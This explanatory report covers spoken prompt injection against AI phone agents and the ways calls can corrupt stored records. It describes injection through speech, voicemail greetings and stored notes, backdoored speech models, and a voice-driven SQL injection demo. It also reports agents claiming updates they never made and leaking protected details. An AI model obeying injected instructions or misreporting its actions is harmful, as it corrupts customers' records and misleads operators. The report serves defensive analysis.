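# Spoken prompt injection against AI phone agents and the tampering of stored data

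## What is an AI phone agent, and how can speech give it orders?

An AI phone agent is software that uses a language model to hold phone conversations and can act through connected systems. Organisations use these agents to answer and make customer calls. During a call, the agent can look up an order, move an appointment or correct a phone number in a customer's file. The organisation an agent speaks for is its operator, and any action that creates, changes or deletes stored data is a write.

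An agent like this is only useful if it acts on what people tell it. This also makes it vulnerable, because anyone who can get words into the call is talking to software that can change records.

### From a spoken sentence to a stored one

Suppose a parcel company's AI agent phones a customer to confirm tomorrow's delivery, and she says, "I've moved, it's 40 Mill Lane now." If the agent is cascaded, it turns her speech into text, passes the text to a language model and reads the reply aloud. Her words therefore pass through several separate programs before anything changes in the company's records.

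Twilio, a company that connects phone calls to other firms' software, delivers a caller's speech in mu-law, an old compressed telephone format, at 8,000 samples a second. Audio sampled at that rate can't hold any frequency above 4,000 hertz, so part of the difference between an "s" and an "f" is lost before speech recognition begins. A developer can run the remaining steps on services they choose or, according to Twilio's *Media Streams*, leave the speech steps to Twilio. OpenAI offers one connection in which the telephone provider exchanges audio with OpenAI directly, and another in which the operator's application relays it. The choice matters a little for security, because an operator who wants to examine the sound before the model receives it needs the relay.

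Next, speech recognition converts the speech to text, without sorting harmless words from harmful ones. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious speech, says spoken commands work against voice systems because recognition transcribes them as accurately as everything else. The transcript may contain errors, such as "Hill Lane" for "Mill Lane".

The operator's software then assembles the text that the language model receives. This starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (confirm the customer's identity first, keep answers short, and so on), followed by a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the newest line of transcript. The model generates more text from this input, either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out. For example, *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) defines a tool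 named update_address for a simulated logistics agent. The tool takes a session token, a shipment number, the type of address and the new address. The model fills in these fields, then ordinary code runs whatever checks the developer wrote and saves the address in the database. The result returns to the model as text, the model writes an answer, and speech synthesis reads it to the customer.

A phone agent updates the saved record and gives its spoken answer in separate steps, so the two can disagree. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had a simulated customer talk to voice agents over simulated telephone audio about 278 tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, then compared the database with the correct end state. They also read 91 of the failed conversations. In one, the agent told the customer that it had updated her shipping address, but it had made no tool call.

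The conversation history can also contain words the customer never heard. According to a summary by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, OpenAI warned in a 2025 workshop that after an interruption the agent's text doesn't match what the listener heard unless the developer reconciles the two. A customer who talks over the read-back of her address may thus miss a mistake in it, even though the history shows that the agent read it out. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends listening to the confirmation and checking whether the right appointment was saved.

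Stored data can also contradict the caller. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), another set of simulated phone calls, gives the agent a payment-card service with its own database. A lookup there may return facts that conflict with the caller's story, or several cards where the caller mentioned one. The model then has both the caller's words and the database result in its input, and has to choose which to act on.

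### When the model receives the sound itself

Each stage of the cascade adds delay, and the transcript keeps only the words of the sentence. Developers have therefore built audio-language models, which take in sound directly, without a transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs. Some models cut the sound into discrete units and treat them like extra words in the vocabulary. Others convert it into continuous numerical features and project these into the same space as the text. Hybrid models do both. In all three designs, a single model receives sound and text as one combined input.

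An audio-language model processes sound directly, so it retains tone of voice, background noise and the speaker's identity. It can answer an irritated customer differently from a cheerful one, and it can issue a tool call straight from the sound. But the operator loses a checkpoint that a cascade provides, where the exact text the model acts on can be stored or run through a policy check before the model replies. An operator can still transcribe the audio separately, but that transcript is only another interpretation of the same sound and may not match the model's.

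OpenAI also describes an arrangement between the two, in which one model listens and speaks continuously while a separate backend does the reasoning and calls the tools. Permissions and business records stay with the operator's application, so the operator can refuse a write whichever speech model it chooses.

A model with direct access to sound can't always tell which sounds it should respond to. Ray and colleagues measured how often agents ignored sounds that needed no response, such as a cough, an "mm-hmm", or a "hold on" meant for somebody else in the room. Under realistic noise, OpenAI's agent did so 6% of the time, Google's 54% and xAI's 57%. An agent that answers a remark meant for someone else is treating a bystander's speech as part of the conversation. The test involved no attacks, and the models date from December 2025 to February 2026, so newer ones may do better.

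It didn't stop agents from mishearing, either. Agents in the same experiment failed to take down names and email addresses even when the customer spelled them letter by letter, and a transcription error by the agent was the first serious mistake in 26 of the 91 failed conversations. The researchers tested no cascaded agents, so their figures can't show whether a separate transcript would have helped.

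### Prompt injection, and the boundary that isn't there

Prompt injection is input from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction, against the operator's or user's intent. Audio-channel injection is prompt injection that arrives as sound, either as plain speech or as a signal that people do not recognise as a command.

Researchers distinguish a direct and an indirect form. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, a study of text agents, write the agent's decision as

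$$T = A(I_{sys}, I_u, C)$$

where $A$ is the agent, $I_{sys}$ the system prompt, $I_u$ the user's request, $C$ any outside content that the agent reads (an email, a web page), and $T$ the resulting tool call, if there is one. In direct injection the attacker is the user and adds a malicious instruction to $I_u$. In indirect injection the user is innocent, and the attacker has planted the instruction in $C$. The attacker can't touch $I_{sys}$ or the tools in either case.

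A customer who tries to talk a phone agent out of its rules is attempting direct injection. The injection is indirect if the instruction comes from a video playing in her kitchen, or from a note in her file that the agent reads during the call. The distinction is harder to draw during a call, because her voice and the video reach the agent mixed into a single signal and nothing forces the model to separate them. Chen and colleagues observe that audio can be data and instruction at the same time, and they consider audio-language models particularly exposed for that reason.

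In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an article by David C, its technical director for platforms research, on why a developer can't just tell the model which part is which. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* starts with SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's form input straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

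A language model has no such separate slot. It predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it, and the system prompt, the customer's words and the database result are all part of that one sequence. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the operator's part priority. David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

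The overlay offers some protection. When Ying and colleagues attacked undefended text agents indirectly, across 629 attack cases, six of their seven ways of presenting the planted instruction succeeded only 2 to 4% of the time, while the seventh succeeded 45% of the time. Direct injection succeeded in 83 to 97% of attempts, but on a different set of tasks, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable. The indirect results are about what one would expect from a learned tendency, which works against most phrasings but fails against some, and an attacker can search for one that succeeds. The researchers also report that agents can often recognise an injection when asked about it, yet still act on it while using tools.

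David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers should therefore judge the risk by the tools the model can call. If it can call update_address, the worst case is that an attacker can call update_address too.

The SQL comparison leaves out that a phone agent has to act on what callers say. A website never needs to treat the text in its name field as a command, so it loses nothing by keeping the two strictly separate. But the parcel company wants "I've moved, it's 40 Mill Lane now" to change its database, and an agent that treated all speech as inert data would be safe but useless. Even a perfect boundary between the system prompt and the conversation wouldn't settle which requests the caller has the authority to make, or whether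 what she says is true. A stranger can corrupt the record without injecting any instruction, by giving a false address when the agent asks for one.

### The damage, and who might do it

An attacker who steers a phone agent can make it disclose data, such as somebody's balance, take an unauthorised action, such as sending a payment, or alter data, so that a file holds a wrong address, a consent that nobody gave, or an appointment that nobody made. This report is about the third. The categories overlap, since a fraudulent payment also changes a balance, but Li and colleagues also separate them, testing privacy leakage, privilege escalation and data poisoning as different scenarios. Unlike the other two, altering data can leave no sign of trouble when the call ends. Nobody has lost money yet and no secret has got out, but the next employee or program to open the file will treat the false entry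 as fact.

The obvious attacker is the person on the line, who needs no special equipment or knowledge of how the model works. They hear every answer, so if the agent refuses, they can reword the request and try again.

A third party can also attack if he can get sound into the call, either from the same room or through a recording that somebody plays. He usually can't steer the conversation, and to go unnoticed he has to hide the command from anyone listening. Chen and colleagues studied this kind of attacker by tampering with recordings that users give to an assistant. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) considered the same kind of attacker in *Piggybacking on Perception*, where they treated the user's voice as trusted and all surrounding sound as untrusted. Both groups worked with voice assistants and other audio-capable models, and Liu's group also used a smartphone, but neither tested a telephone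 call.

The remaining attacker takes no part in the call, but tampers with the speech model before the operator installs it. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech models to misbehave whenever one particular person speaks in their ordinary voice, with no added sound. A cascade does not prevent this, because the corrupted recogniser can itself append an instruction to the transcript. The researchers tested the attack on recorded speech, again not on telephone calls.

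## What is different when the agent places the call?

When the operator's system places the call, the person who answers didn't choose the time and may not be the customer. The agent usually has the customer's file open already, because the operator took the number from it. So a stranger who answers doesn't have to give a name or an account number for the agent to find a record to change, as he normally would on an inbound call.

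### From contact list to follow-up

A dental practice that wants to remind 400 patients about next week's appointments might export a contact list from its records. Each row has the patient's name, phone number and appointment time, plus an identifier that links it to the patient's file. A careful operator removes people who have asked not to be called and checks for numbers that now belong to someone else. In the US, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created a Reassigned Numbers Database for this purpose. The law doesn't strictly require callers to consult it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), but a caller who checked and found no reassignment has a legal defence if the wrong person answers.

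A dialler, the software that places the calls, then works through the contact list. It spaces the calls out, retries numbers that nobody answers, and connects the agent when somebody picks up. The agent's input usually includes details from the list, so the agent can begin with "I'm calling about Thursday at ten."

When the call ends, the system saves a result code, a short label from a fixed list (confirmed, no answer, voicemail, wrong number, do not call). Depending on the product, the agent picks the code during the call or another program works it out from the transcript afterwards. The system also saves notes, often a summary written by a language model.

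The outcome code recorded for a call determines what happens next, often without anyone reading the notes. "No answer" puts the number back in the queue, "confirmed" takes it out, and a request to call at five schedules another call. So an outbound call changes stored data even if nobody on the line asked for a change.

Good figures on how many calls AI agents place are hard to find. The Congressional Research Service, using data from the call-blocking company YouMail, reports 4.2 billion robocalls in the US in April 2026, or about 13 per person. But that total doesn't separate calls made by AI agents from calls that play an ordinary recording, most of which don't save anything people say.

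### What the agent has to find out

An appointment reminder is among the simplest uses. Other campaigns need the agent to fill in more fields from the conversation.

| Purpose of the call | Fields the agent fills from what it hears | What the operator does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lead | Interest, budget, contact details, consent to further calls | Passes the lead to a salesperson or drops it |
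| Appointment reminder | Confirmed, cancelled or moved; the new time | Keeps the slot or gives it to someone else |
| Debt collection | Identity, promise to pay (amount and date), dispute, new address or employer | Pauses, continues or redirects collection |
| Survey | Answers, eligibility, refusal | Adds the answers to a dataset |
| Delivery | New address, delivery time, permission to leave the parcel with a neighbour | Reroutes or reschedules the parcel |

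Any of these calls can also produce a callback time, a note that the number is wrong, or a request not to call again.

For many of these fields, the operator has nothing to check the answer against. A parcel company can check that 40 Mill Lane exists, but not that the customer lives there. A promise to pay or a survey answer exists only because somebody gave it on the phone. An attacker can therefore falsify these fields by lying, without any prompt injection.

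False answers can also have legal effects. Mondaq's *TCPA Tracker* summarises an August 2026 ruling about a man who answered "Yes" to a marketing text message. He later said he had only feigned interest to find out who was contacting him, but the court held that his "Yes" counted as consent. The case involved text messages, but an AI phone agent that asks for consent collects the same kind of answer.

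An agent can also fill in a field incorrectly even when the person answers honestly and clearly. National Law Review's *AI Robocalls, TCPA, and Texas Converge in Class Action* describes a pending class action in which a woman alleges that an AI agent called her on behalf of three law firms looking for people with injury claims. She says she answered "no" several times, but the agent kept trying to sell her legal services.

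### The operator knows the number, but not who answered

Debt collectors use the term "right party contact" for reaching the person they meant to call. This is harder to establish on an outbound call, according to *AI Agents Calling Third Parties*, an article in the collection trade publication insideARM. People who call a company expect to give their date of birth or the last digits of their Social Security number, but most hang up if a stranger calls them and asks for the same details.

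The collector can't easily reassure them, either. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, the main US law on collectors' behaviour, protects debtors from having their debts revealed to other people. According to insideARM, the collector therefore can't explain the call until it has confirmed who is on the line, and can't identify itself unless the person asks. The article suggests offering a small piece of information, such as part of the address or date of birth, so that the person feels known and supplies the rest. This may well get more people to cooperate, but it also weakens the check, because a housemate can complete the address as easily as the debtor can and a relative probably knows the birthday.

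Suppose the debtor's brother answers and says who he is. The collector may ask him only for "location information", meaning the debtor's address, phone number and employer. The Act also forbids telling him that his brother owes money. It generally allows only one contact with him, unless he asks for another or the collector reasonably believes that his first answer was wrong or incomplete. These rules protect the debtor's privacy, but a false answer to any of the three permitted questions would corrupt that field in the debtor's record, and the collector has little room to call again to check it.

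A collector may discuss a debt with the debtor's spouse, but insideARM says it can't ask the spouse to pay unless he or she is also legally responsible. If an agent takes a promise to pay from a spouse who isn't responsible, it saves an entry that shouldn't exist. insideARM doubts that an AI agent can reliably make this distinction, and state laws also differ. Its article grew out of a discussion among people in the industry, one of whom had met a vendor eager to run AI campaigns that deliberately call spouses, an idea the others disliked. The article recommends starting with inbound calls instead, based on experience rather than testing.

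Other industries face fewer restrictions on what they can say, but they have the same trouble knowing who answered. A customer may have given up the number years ago, or share it with a family. Caller-ID authentication doesn't help, because it verifies only the number a call comes from. Contact lists may also come to include more numbers that customers didn't supply. National Law Review's *FCC Revises TCPA Opt-Out Rules* explains that from 25 November 2026, US banks may send certain fraud alerts without prior consent to mobile numbers from other "reliable sources", including an authorised family member on the account and another financial institution's records. Banks and consumer groups had argued that such numbers very probably belong to the customer. That is enough certainty for sending a warning, but not for accepting a change of address from whoever answers.

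### When a machine answers

A machine, most commonly voicemail, may answer the call instead of a person. Diallers try to recognise a voicemail greeting and either hang up or leave a message, but they can mistake the greeting for a live person. The agent then receives the recorded words as if somebody had just spoken them.

When an agent places the call, an attacker who owns the number can record a greeting that contains an instruction and needn't be present when the agent calls. Inbound lines don't offer this option. The instruction would reach every agent that dials the number and listens. This is an inference from how the agents work, not a test result.

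Some phones have a call-screening assistant, which asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the owner decides whether to answer. An outbound agent has to recognise that it is talking to the assistant and not the customer. Otherwise it could record the assistant's "thank you, I'll pass that on" in the notes as the customer's response.

Other software answers calls to deceive the caller. Robokiller, a call-blocking app, has "Answer Bots" that play recorded messages to keep unwanted callers talking and waste their time, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI sales agent could easily mistake such a bot for an interested customer and save a false lead. That entry might bring more calls to someone who installed the app to avoid them.

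If another AI agent answers, each agent receives the other's words as input, so either can inject instructions into the other. There may also be no human listening to notice that the conversation has gone wrong.

### Fewer attempts, until somebody calls back

An attacker can call an inbound line whenever and as often as he likes. If the agent refuses him, he can hang up and try again with an agent that may have no record of the last attempt. In an outbound campaign, the operator decides whom to call and when, so the attacker may get only one conversation.

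The difference can be large. If a trick works with probability $p$ in each call, and the calls are independent, the chance that it works at least once in $n$ calls is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A trick that works in 3% of calls therefore has about a 46% chance of working at least once in twenty calls. The 3% is only an illustration, and real calls aren't fully independent. The formula also doesn't account for people trying several times in one call.

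An attacker can get around the limit by calling back, if the number leads to an agent that can open the same records. Anybody who has received one outbound call can then make as many inbound calls as they like. In a Massachusetts lawsuit summarised in Mondaq's *Car Dealer Chauffeured Into TCPA Wrong Number Case*, a man alleges that a car dealer trying to reach somebody else left him a message in a robotic voice, and that he called back, asked the voice that answered whether it was real, and was told that it was AI. He was trying to identify the caller, not attack anything.

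People need a way to reach a company that has called them, so removing the number isn't a simple fix. US rules require callers to disclose a phone number in prerecorded calls. *Look Who's Calling* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025) reports that the FCC proposed amending that requirement in October 2025. An operator can instead limit what the agent on the return line may change, or have it treat the call as new and verify the caller as it would anyone else.

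An attacker can also get more attempts by asking the agent to call again later, and can often get a sales call by filling in a web form. Limiting the number of calls to each person still helps, but only if the limit includes callbacks they requested.

The likely attackers also differ. A stranger anywhere in the world can dial an inbound line and try to pass as a customer. To corrupt that customer's record through an outbound call, he first has to get the operator to dial a phone he controls. This is easier for people close to the customer, such as an ex-partner who still has the customer's old phone, and easiest for customers themselves. Some customers have a motive. For example, a debtor could tamper with his own record by convincing the agent that he has already paid.

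### What the law requires of an artificial voice

US law treats outbound and inbound agents differently. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Unless a call is an emergency or exempt, the operator therefore needs the called person's prior express consent, which must be in writing for marketing calls. The agent must state at the start of the call which business is responsible for it, and marketing calls must offer a way to opt out. The FCC ruled out an exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live human agent.

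The duty to name the business is hard to reconcile with the advice for debt collectors above. A human collector can wait until asked to name the company, but an artificial voice must name it at the start, before the listener's identity is confirmed.

These rules don't cover agents that answer calls. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the FCC stated that the 1991 Act's requirements don't extend to technology used on inbound lines. The rules would therefore apply to the dealer's call to the Massachusetts plaintiff, but not to the plaintiff's call back.

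Courts may also disagree with the FCC. In *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that district courts must interpret the 1991 Act for themselves. National Law Review's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision* traces this change through later cases about text messages. But the FCC's view of AI voices has some judicial support, since its ruling cites a 2023 opinion in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes an artificial voice as including one that AI originates.

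The same court narrowed the rule in a different way in January 2026. *Howard v. RNC* concerned a video attached to a political text message, which played only if the recipient pressed a button. The majority held that the Act restricts artificial voices only when they begin a call, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call* (2026). In the majority's example, a live person who first asks whether the recipient will listen to a recording complies with the law. An operator might argue that a human can therefore open a call, get agreement and hand over to an AI agent. But the case didn't involve an AI agent, and the dissenting judge accused the majority of rewriting the statute.

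The FCC's 2024 proposal would also have made callers disclose at the start of each call that they were using AI. Reply comments published by EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, called the extra disclosure unwarranted for many calls that use generative AI. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that a pending bill, H.R. 1027, would establish a disclosure requirement. Under the federal rules described here, an AI agent has to name the business it calls for but needn't volunteer that it is an AI. The consent rule may also loosen for political campaigns. Club for Growth, a political organisation, has asked the FCC to let campaigns call mobile phones with AI voices without prior consent, and The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as pending in October 2026.

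Under new FCC rules that take effect on 25 November 2026, an operator told "stop calling me" in response to an informational call, such as a payment reminder, may apply the request only to that category of call. The same request in response to a marketing call covers all marketing from that operator. Operators may designate one or more automated opt-out methods and disregard requests that arrive any other way, provided they disclose the method clearly on each call. Kelley Drye's *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) notes that AI-voiced marketing calls must still include an automated opt-out.

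This makes a simple request harder for an AI phone agent to record, because the right entry now depends on what kind of call the person was objecting to. But it also limits the damage from a false request. Under a broader rule the FCC had adopted earlier, a housemate who said "stop" to a payment reminder could also have cut off the customer's fraud alerts. That rule never took effect, according to National Law Review's *FCC Narrows the TCPA “Revoke All” Rule*.

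The EU's AI Act requires disclosure. Under Article 50, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but a company would struggle to claim that exception for a realistic voice on an unexpected call. Under the Act's original timetable, the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

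In May 2026, an AI agent calling itself "Daniel" phoned a Brisbane radio host shortly before a live broadcast and tried to talk to her about selling property. It took her several minutes to realise that she wasn't talking to a person. According to her account in the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), the agent didn't initially disclose that it was an AI or that it was recording the call. Australian law generally requires people to announce a recording before the conversation starts. Jean Burgess, a researcher at the centre, said operators can instruct such agents to stay in role and steer the conversation back to the sale. She also objected that people can't tell what happens to the information these calls collect.

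Someone in the host's position has no reason to suspect that software may save a joke or a polite evasion as an entry. If the agent discloses that it is an AI, honest people have a reason to speak more carefully and to ask what it has written down. An attacker also learns that he is talking to a language model, but he could often find that out by asking.

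## How do spoken words become a changed record?

Suppose a clinic's AI phone agent calls patients two days before their appointments. The agent has three tools: confirm_appointment marks a slot as confirmed or cancelled, update_contact_details changes a phone number or an address, and add_note adds a line of text to the patient's file. The system prompt includes an instruction to ask for the patient's date of birth before changing contact details. On Tuesday the agent calls Joan Pike, who has an appointment on Thursday at ten.

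A caller's words can reach a clinic's records by four routes. The agent can make a tool call during the phone call. Afterward, a second model can fill in fields from the transcript. Either model can write a free-text note, and the clinic's systems can store the transcript or the recording itself. A single phone call can use all four routes, so a change that fails on one may still get through on another.

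### A tool call during the conversation

Joan mentions that she has a new mobile number. The agent acts on this only if the model generates a call to update_contact_details. According to Retell, which sells a platform for building phone agents, the agent calls a function whenever the operator's prompt and the function's description tell it to. Vapi, another such platform, also lets the model choose when to call a tool and which values to supply, according to its guide *When to use API Request or Function tools*. Nobody at the clinic approves the change unless the clinic builds that step itself.

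The wording of a tool's description therefore matters a lot, but it can't enforce anything. The description of Vapi's sample tool for placing an order says that it creates one "only after the caller confirms the product and quantity", but only the model reads this. The request that reaches the shop's server contains a product, a quantity and a fixed label for the source. The server can reject a quantity of zero, but it can't tell from this request whether the caller confirmed anything.

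Operators can set some values themselves instead of leaving them to the model. On Retell, an operator can give a field a constant value, which the platform inserts directly. On Vapi, an operator's static values override whatever the model generated. The clinic could use a fixed value to tie each call to one file, since the patient, in this case Joan Pike, is already set when the dialler places the call. If the model fills in the patient number instead, someone on the line could persuade it to enter a different one.

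The agent can also ask before it changes a record. OpenAI's prompting guide for its realtime voice models recommends letting the agent look things up freely, but says that before changing anything it should state the change and wait for a clear yes. The guide also recommends that the agent read numbers back digit by digit and ask people to spell their email addresses. Reading a number back can catch a misheard digit but not a deliberately false number, because the person who gave the number also confirms it. For sounds not meant for the agent, such as a television, the guide suggests giving the model a tool that does nothing, which it can call instead of answering. All of these measures depend on how well the model follows its prompt.

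A check on the clinic's own server doesn't have this weakness. Vapi advises operators to validate any caller-controlled value at its destination before using it for something sensitive. Retell's requests include the transcript so far by default, so the clinic's server could compare the new number with what Joan said and refuse one she never gave. This would catch a number the model had garbled or made up, but it wouldn't catch a lie by the caller.

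Once the request has gone out, Joan can't stop it by speaking. According to Retell, if she interrupts, the agent responds to her, but the request still runs to completion and takes effect. So if she says "no, wait, that's my work number", the work number stays in the file until the agent sends a second request to correct it. Operators can also have Retell retry failed requests automatically. This is off by default, which is sensible because if the clinic's server saves a note but answers too late, a retry may save the same note again.

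### A second model after the call

The clinic may also want a record of whether each patient asked for a callback, or which language they prefer. *Data Collection*, a page in ElevenLabs' documentation, describes how to set this up on the company's voice platform. The operator gives each field a name, a data type and a description of what to look for, and a language model reads the transcript and fills in the values. Retell offers much the same feature and lets operators copy the results into their customer database. Vapi's *Structured outputs examples* includes a ready-made set of fields for healthcare appointment calls.

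On this route, the end of the call triggers the extraction, the operator's settings determine which fields to fill, and the model chooses only the values. A record can therefore change without anyone on the line asking for it or a model deciding to change it. Retell leaves an operator's custom fields empty if the call never connected or no conversation took place. ElevenLabs returns an empty value if the transcript doesn't contain the information or is ambiguous. The clinic's own software might then hold the results for a receptionist to review, or it might immediately overwrite the old values in the patient's file.

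This means a refused request can still succeed. Suppose a stranger answers Joan's old number, can't give her date of birth, and asks the agent to save a new number. The agent correctly refuses, but the number is now in the transcript, and an extractor instructed to find the customer's phone number may well return it. (This follows from how the feature works; it isn't an observed attack.) Vapi's *Structured outputs quickstart* explains that its extractor can also read the system prompt and the results of tool calls, so it may have enough information to recognise the refusal. The field description would still have to instruct it to take refusals into account.

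Joan also never hears the extracted values, so she can't correct them. And the extractor may miss how she said something. Retell's sentiment field, for example, is based only on the transcript and ignores tone and pitch. If Joan sarcastically says "wonderful, do call me every day", a model given only the words could save a request for daily calls.

Vapi checks the extracted values against the operator's rules. For instance, an email address must be in the right format, and a ticket's priority must come from a fixed list. These rules can reject a malformed value, but they can't detect a false phone number in the correct format. Operators can also have Vapi extract a value with a fixed text pattern instead of a language model. A pattern can't follow an instruction hidden in the conversation, but it will still copy a false phone number if the caller gives one.

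AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports information extraction* (2026) announced a similar feature for contact centres. It captures values that people state, such as account numbers, and things it infers, such as what the company promised to do next. Staff see the results while they finish their work on the contact, so someone who took part in the conversation can notice a mistake, whereas no one at the clinic took part in a call made by an AI agent.

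### A note in free text

A note can contain any sentence, including a false allegation or an order to whoever reads the file next, whereas a phone number has a format and an appointment is either confirmed or cancelled. The agent can write a note during the call with add_note, or a model can write one afterwards. Retell includes a summary with every call, and Vapi's sample support ticket has a field for follow-up notes. The note gets written for the same reasons as on the two routes above, but much less can stop it. The clinic can limit the length of a note or strip out unusual characters, but neither helps against a short, well-written lie. To catch one, somebody has to read the notes before they enter the file, which takes away much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

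Tools built for other purposes can also include free text. In the bank that Li and colleagues simulated, the agent has to give a memo with each transfer, a reason for freezing an account and a justification for raising a credit limit. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that flexible fields like these add to an agent's attack surface because they can carry information that the tool's designer never intended.

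Notes and summaries also tend to omit who said what. Vapi's quickstart suggests testing the extractor by playing a customer who can't log in and says this is "pretty urgent for me". The sample result gives the ticket a priority of "urgent" and includes a note that the customer needs immediate assistance. The caller's opinion is now recorded as fact, and any program that sorts tickets by priority will move this one up. The sample result also contains a phone number that isn't in the suggested test sentence. It may come from the call's metadata, which the extractor can also read, but the saved field doesn't show its source.

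The clinic would face the same problem with a note that reads "Patient's number now ends in 0188". If the agent had instead written "The person who answered gave the correct date of birth and said her number now ends in 0188", a receptionist could judge how much to trust the new number.

### The saved transcript and recording

A call transcript can be stored automatically, without any action by a model. After each call, ElevenLabs can send the operator's server the full transcript and, separately, the audio of the whole conversation. AWS's post-call analytics produces two to four files per call, depending on whether the operator wants redacted versions, unredacted versions or both. Once the operator chooses a setting, the system keeps everything that people say on its calls, including requests that the agent refused.

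Redaction doesn't help much here. It is meant to remove sensitive values, so it can leave in a false address or an instruction to a future reader. Sensitive values may also remain in some places, because AWS's information extraction reads the raw conversation before redaction.

Turning off storage in one place doesn't necessarily prevent a copy in another. Vapi's mode for customers subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, doesn't store extracted results by default, but it still sends them to the customer's server. Retell's live requests include the transcript by default, so any server that handles a tool call receives everything said up to that point.

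A transcript that contains a lie still correctly shows that somebody said it, so it isn't a false record in quite the same way as a wrong phone number. Problems arise when an employee or a model treats the transcript as a source of facts about the patient, or when a model follows an instruction in it.

### Four ways to corrupt the record

The simplest way to corrupt a record is to give the agent a false value for a field it is allowed to change. For example, Joan's sister answers Joan's phone, pretends to be her, gives the correct date of birth and supplies a different number. The agent asks the right questions and saves the new number, so Joan's file is wrong even though all the software worked as designed.

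A person can also get the agent to write to a field or record unrelated to the phone call. For example, when a clinic's agent calls to confirm Joan's appointment, somebody might persuade it to change the address in a neighbour's file. Dong and colleagues distinguish between a tool call that is valid in form and one that the agent has authority to make. A tool call that changes the neighbour's address can have every field filled in correctly and still lack that authority.

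Their experiment tested disclosure in text and involved no phone calls or stored records. They asked models to prepare a product offer and included a memo claiming that the offer required personal details such as age and income, which a stated policy prohibited disclosing. The models often copied the details into the tool call. Stricter policy wording reduced this, but under the strictest version three Claude configurations still disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. A clinic that relies on a sentence in the system prompt to keep its agent in the right file should expect the agent to sometimes go outside it.

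An attacker can also corrupt a record by getting the agent to save instruction-like text as data. For example, the attacker might have it add a note to Joan's file addressed to the next model that opens the file. Her phone number and appointment don't change, and the agent is acting within its authority because it is allowed to add notes. This is called stored injection, and it has no effect until a model reads the note.

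The oldest kind is SQL injection, in which input containing database syntax becomes part of a query. *How to Hack Your Alexa using a Voice Command-SQL Injection* (Lynn, 2019) describes a spoken version by Tal Melamed of the security company Protego Labs, and *Apps vulnerable to SQL injection by way of virtual assistant verbal commands* (Barth) gives more detail. Melamed built a sample banking application for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When he asked for an administrator's account, Alexa refused. He tried again with a number followed by a condition that is always true, and the application gave him access to every row in the database.

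Protego listed three requirements for the attack: the application has to use an SQL database, it has to be vulnerable to SQL injection, and a vulnerable query has to include a whole number. The third is probably there because numbers in an SQL query don't need quotation marks. Text sits between quotation marks, which an attacker has to close before adding anything, and it's hard to get a speech system to write down a stray quotation mark.

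Melamed gave another demonstration at the Black Hat Europe conference, where he read out a hypothetical customer's balance. The Daily Swig's *Amazon's voice assistant wisecracks its way through SQL injection attacks* reports that his application put Alexa's input into database queries without checking it. The flaw was therefore in the application, which he had written for the demonstration, and not in Alexa. Both demonstrations used a voice assistant, not a telephone, and both exposed data without changing it, though David C notes that SQL injection can also change data.

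### Why parameterised queries stop only one of them

A program at the clinic that uses parameterised queries might change a phone number with this command:

`UPDATE patients SET phone = ? WHERE patient_id = ?`

The two missing values are sent separately from the command, so the database treats the value for the first question mark as a phone number, even if it contains SQL. At worst, Joan's file contains a nonsensical phone number, and the rest of the database is unharmed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that this protection is complete, since a programmer who applies it incorrectly can fix the mistake and be fully safe again.

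But a false phone number can still fill the first question mark, because it is a phone number. The neighbour's patient number can fill the second, because the database has no information about whom the clinic meant to call. If the agent saves a note containing an instruction, the parameterised query stores it word for word, and the next model to open the file receives the instruction intact. The query keeps the database from executing a value as code, but it doesn't check whether the value is true or belongs in that file, or keep a language model from misreading it later.

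Escaping, an older defence against SQL injection, adds a mark to a special character to show that it is ordinary text. This defence doesn't carry over to language models either. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant text imitating the structure of trusted data. In one example, the body of an email contains what looks like a second email from somebody else. Escaping would have kept a conventional program from being fooled, but language models often took the marked characters for real structure. The paper calls this agent data injection, because the agent mistakes untrusted data for trusted data.

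The tests covered only text agents, and a caller can't easily say a curly bracket aloud. But imprecise imitations also worked, so a note that merely resembles an official entry could conceivably mislead a model that reads the clinic's files.

### Is a lie prompt injection?

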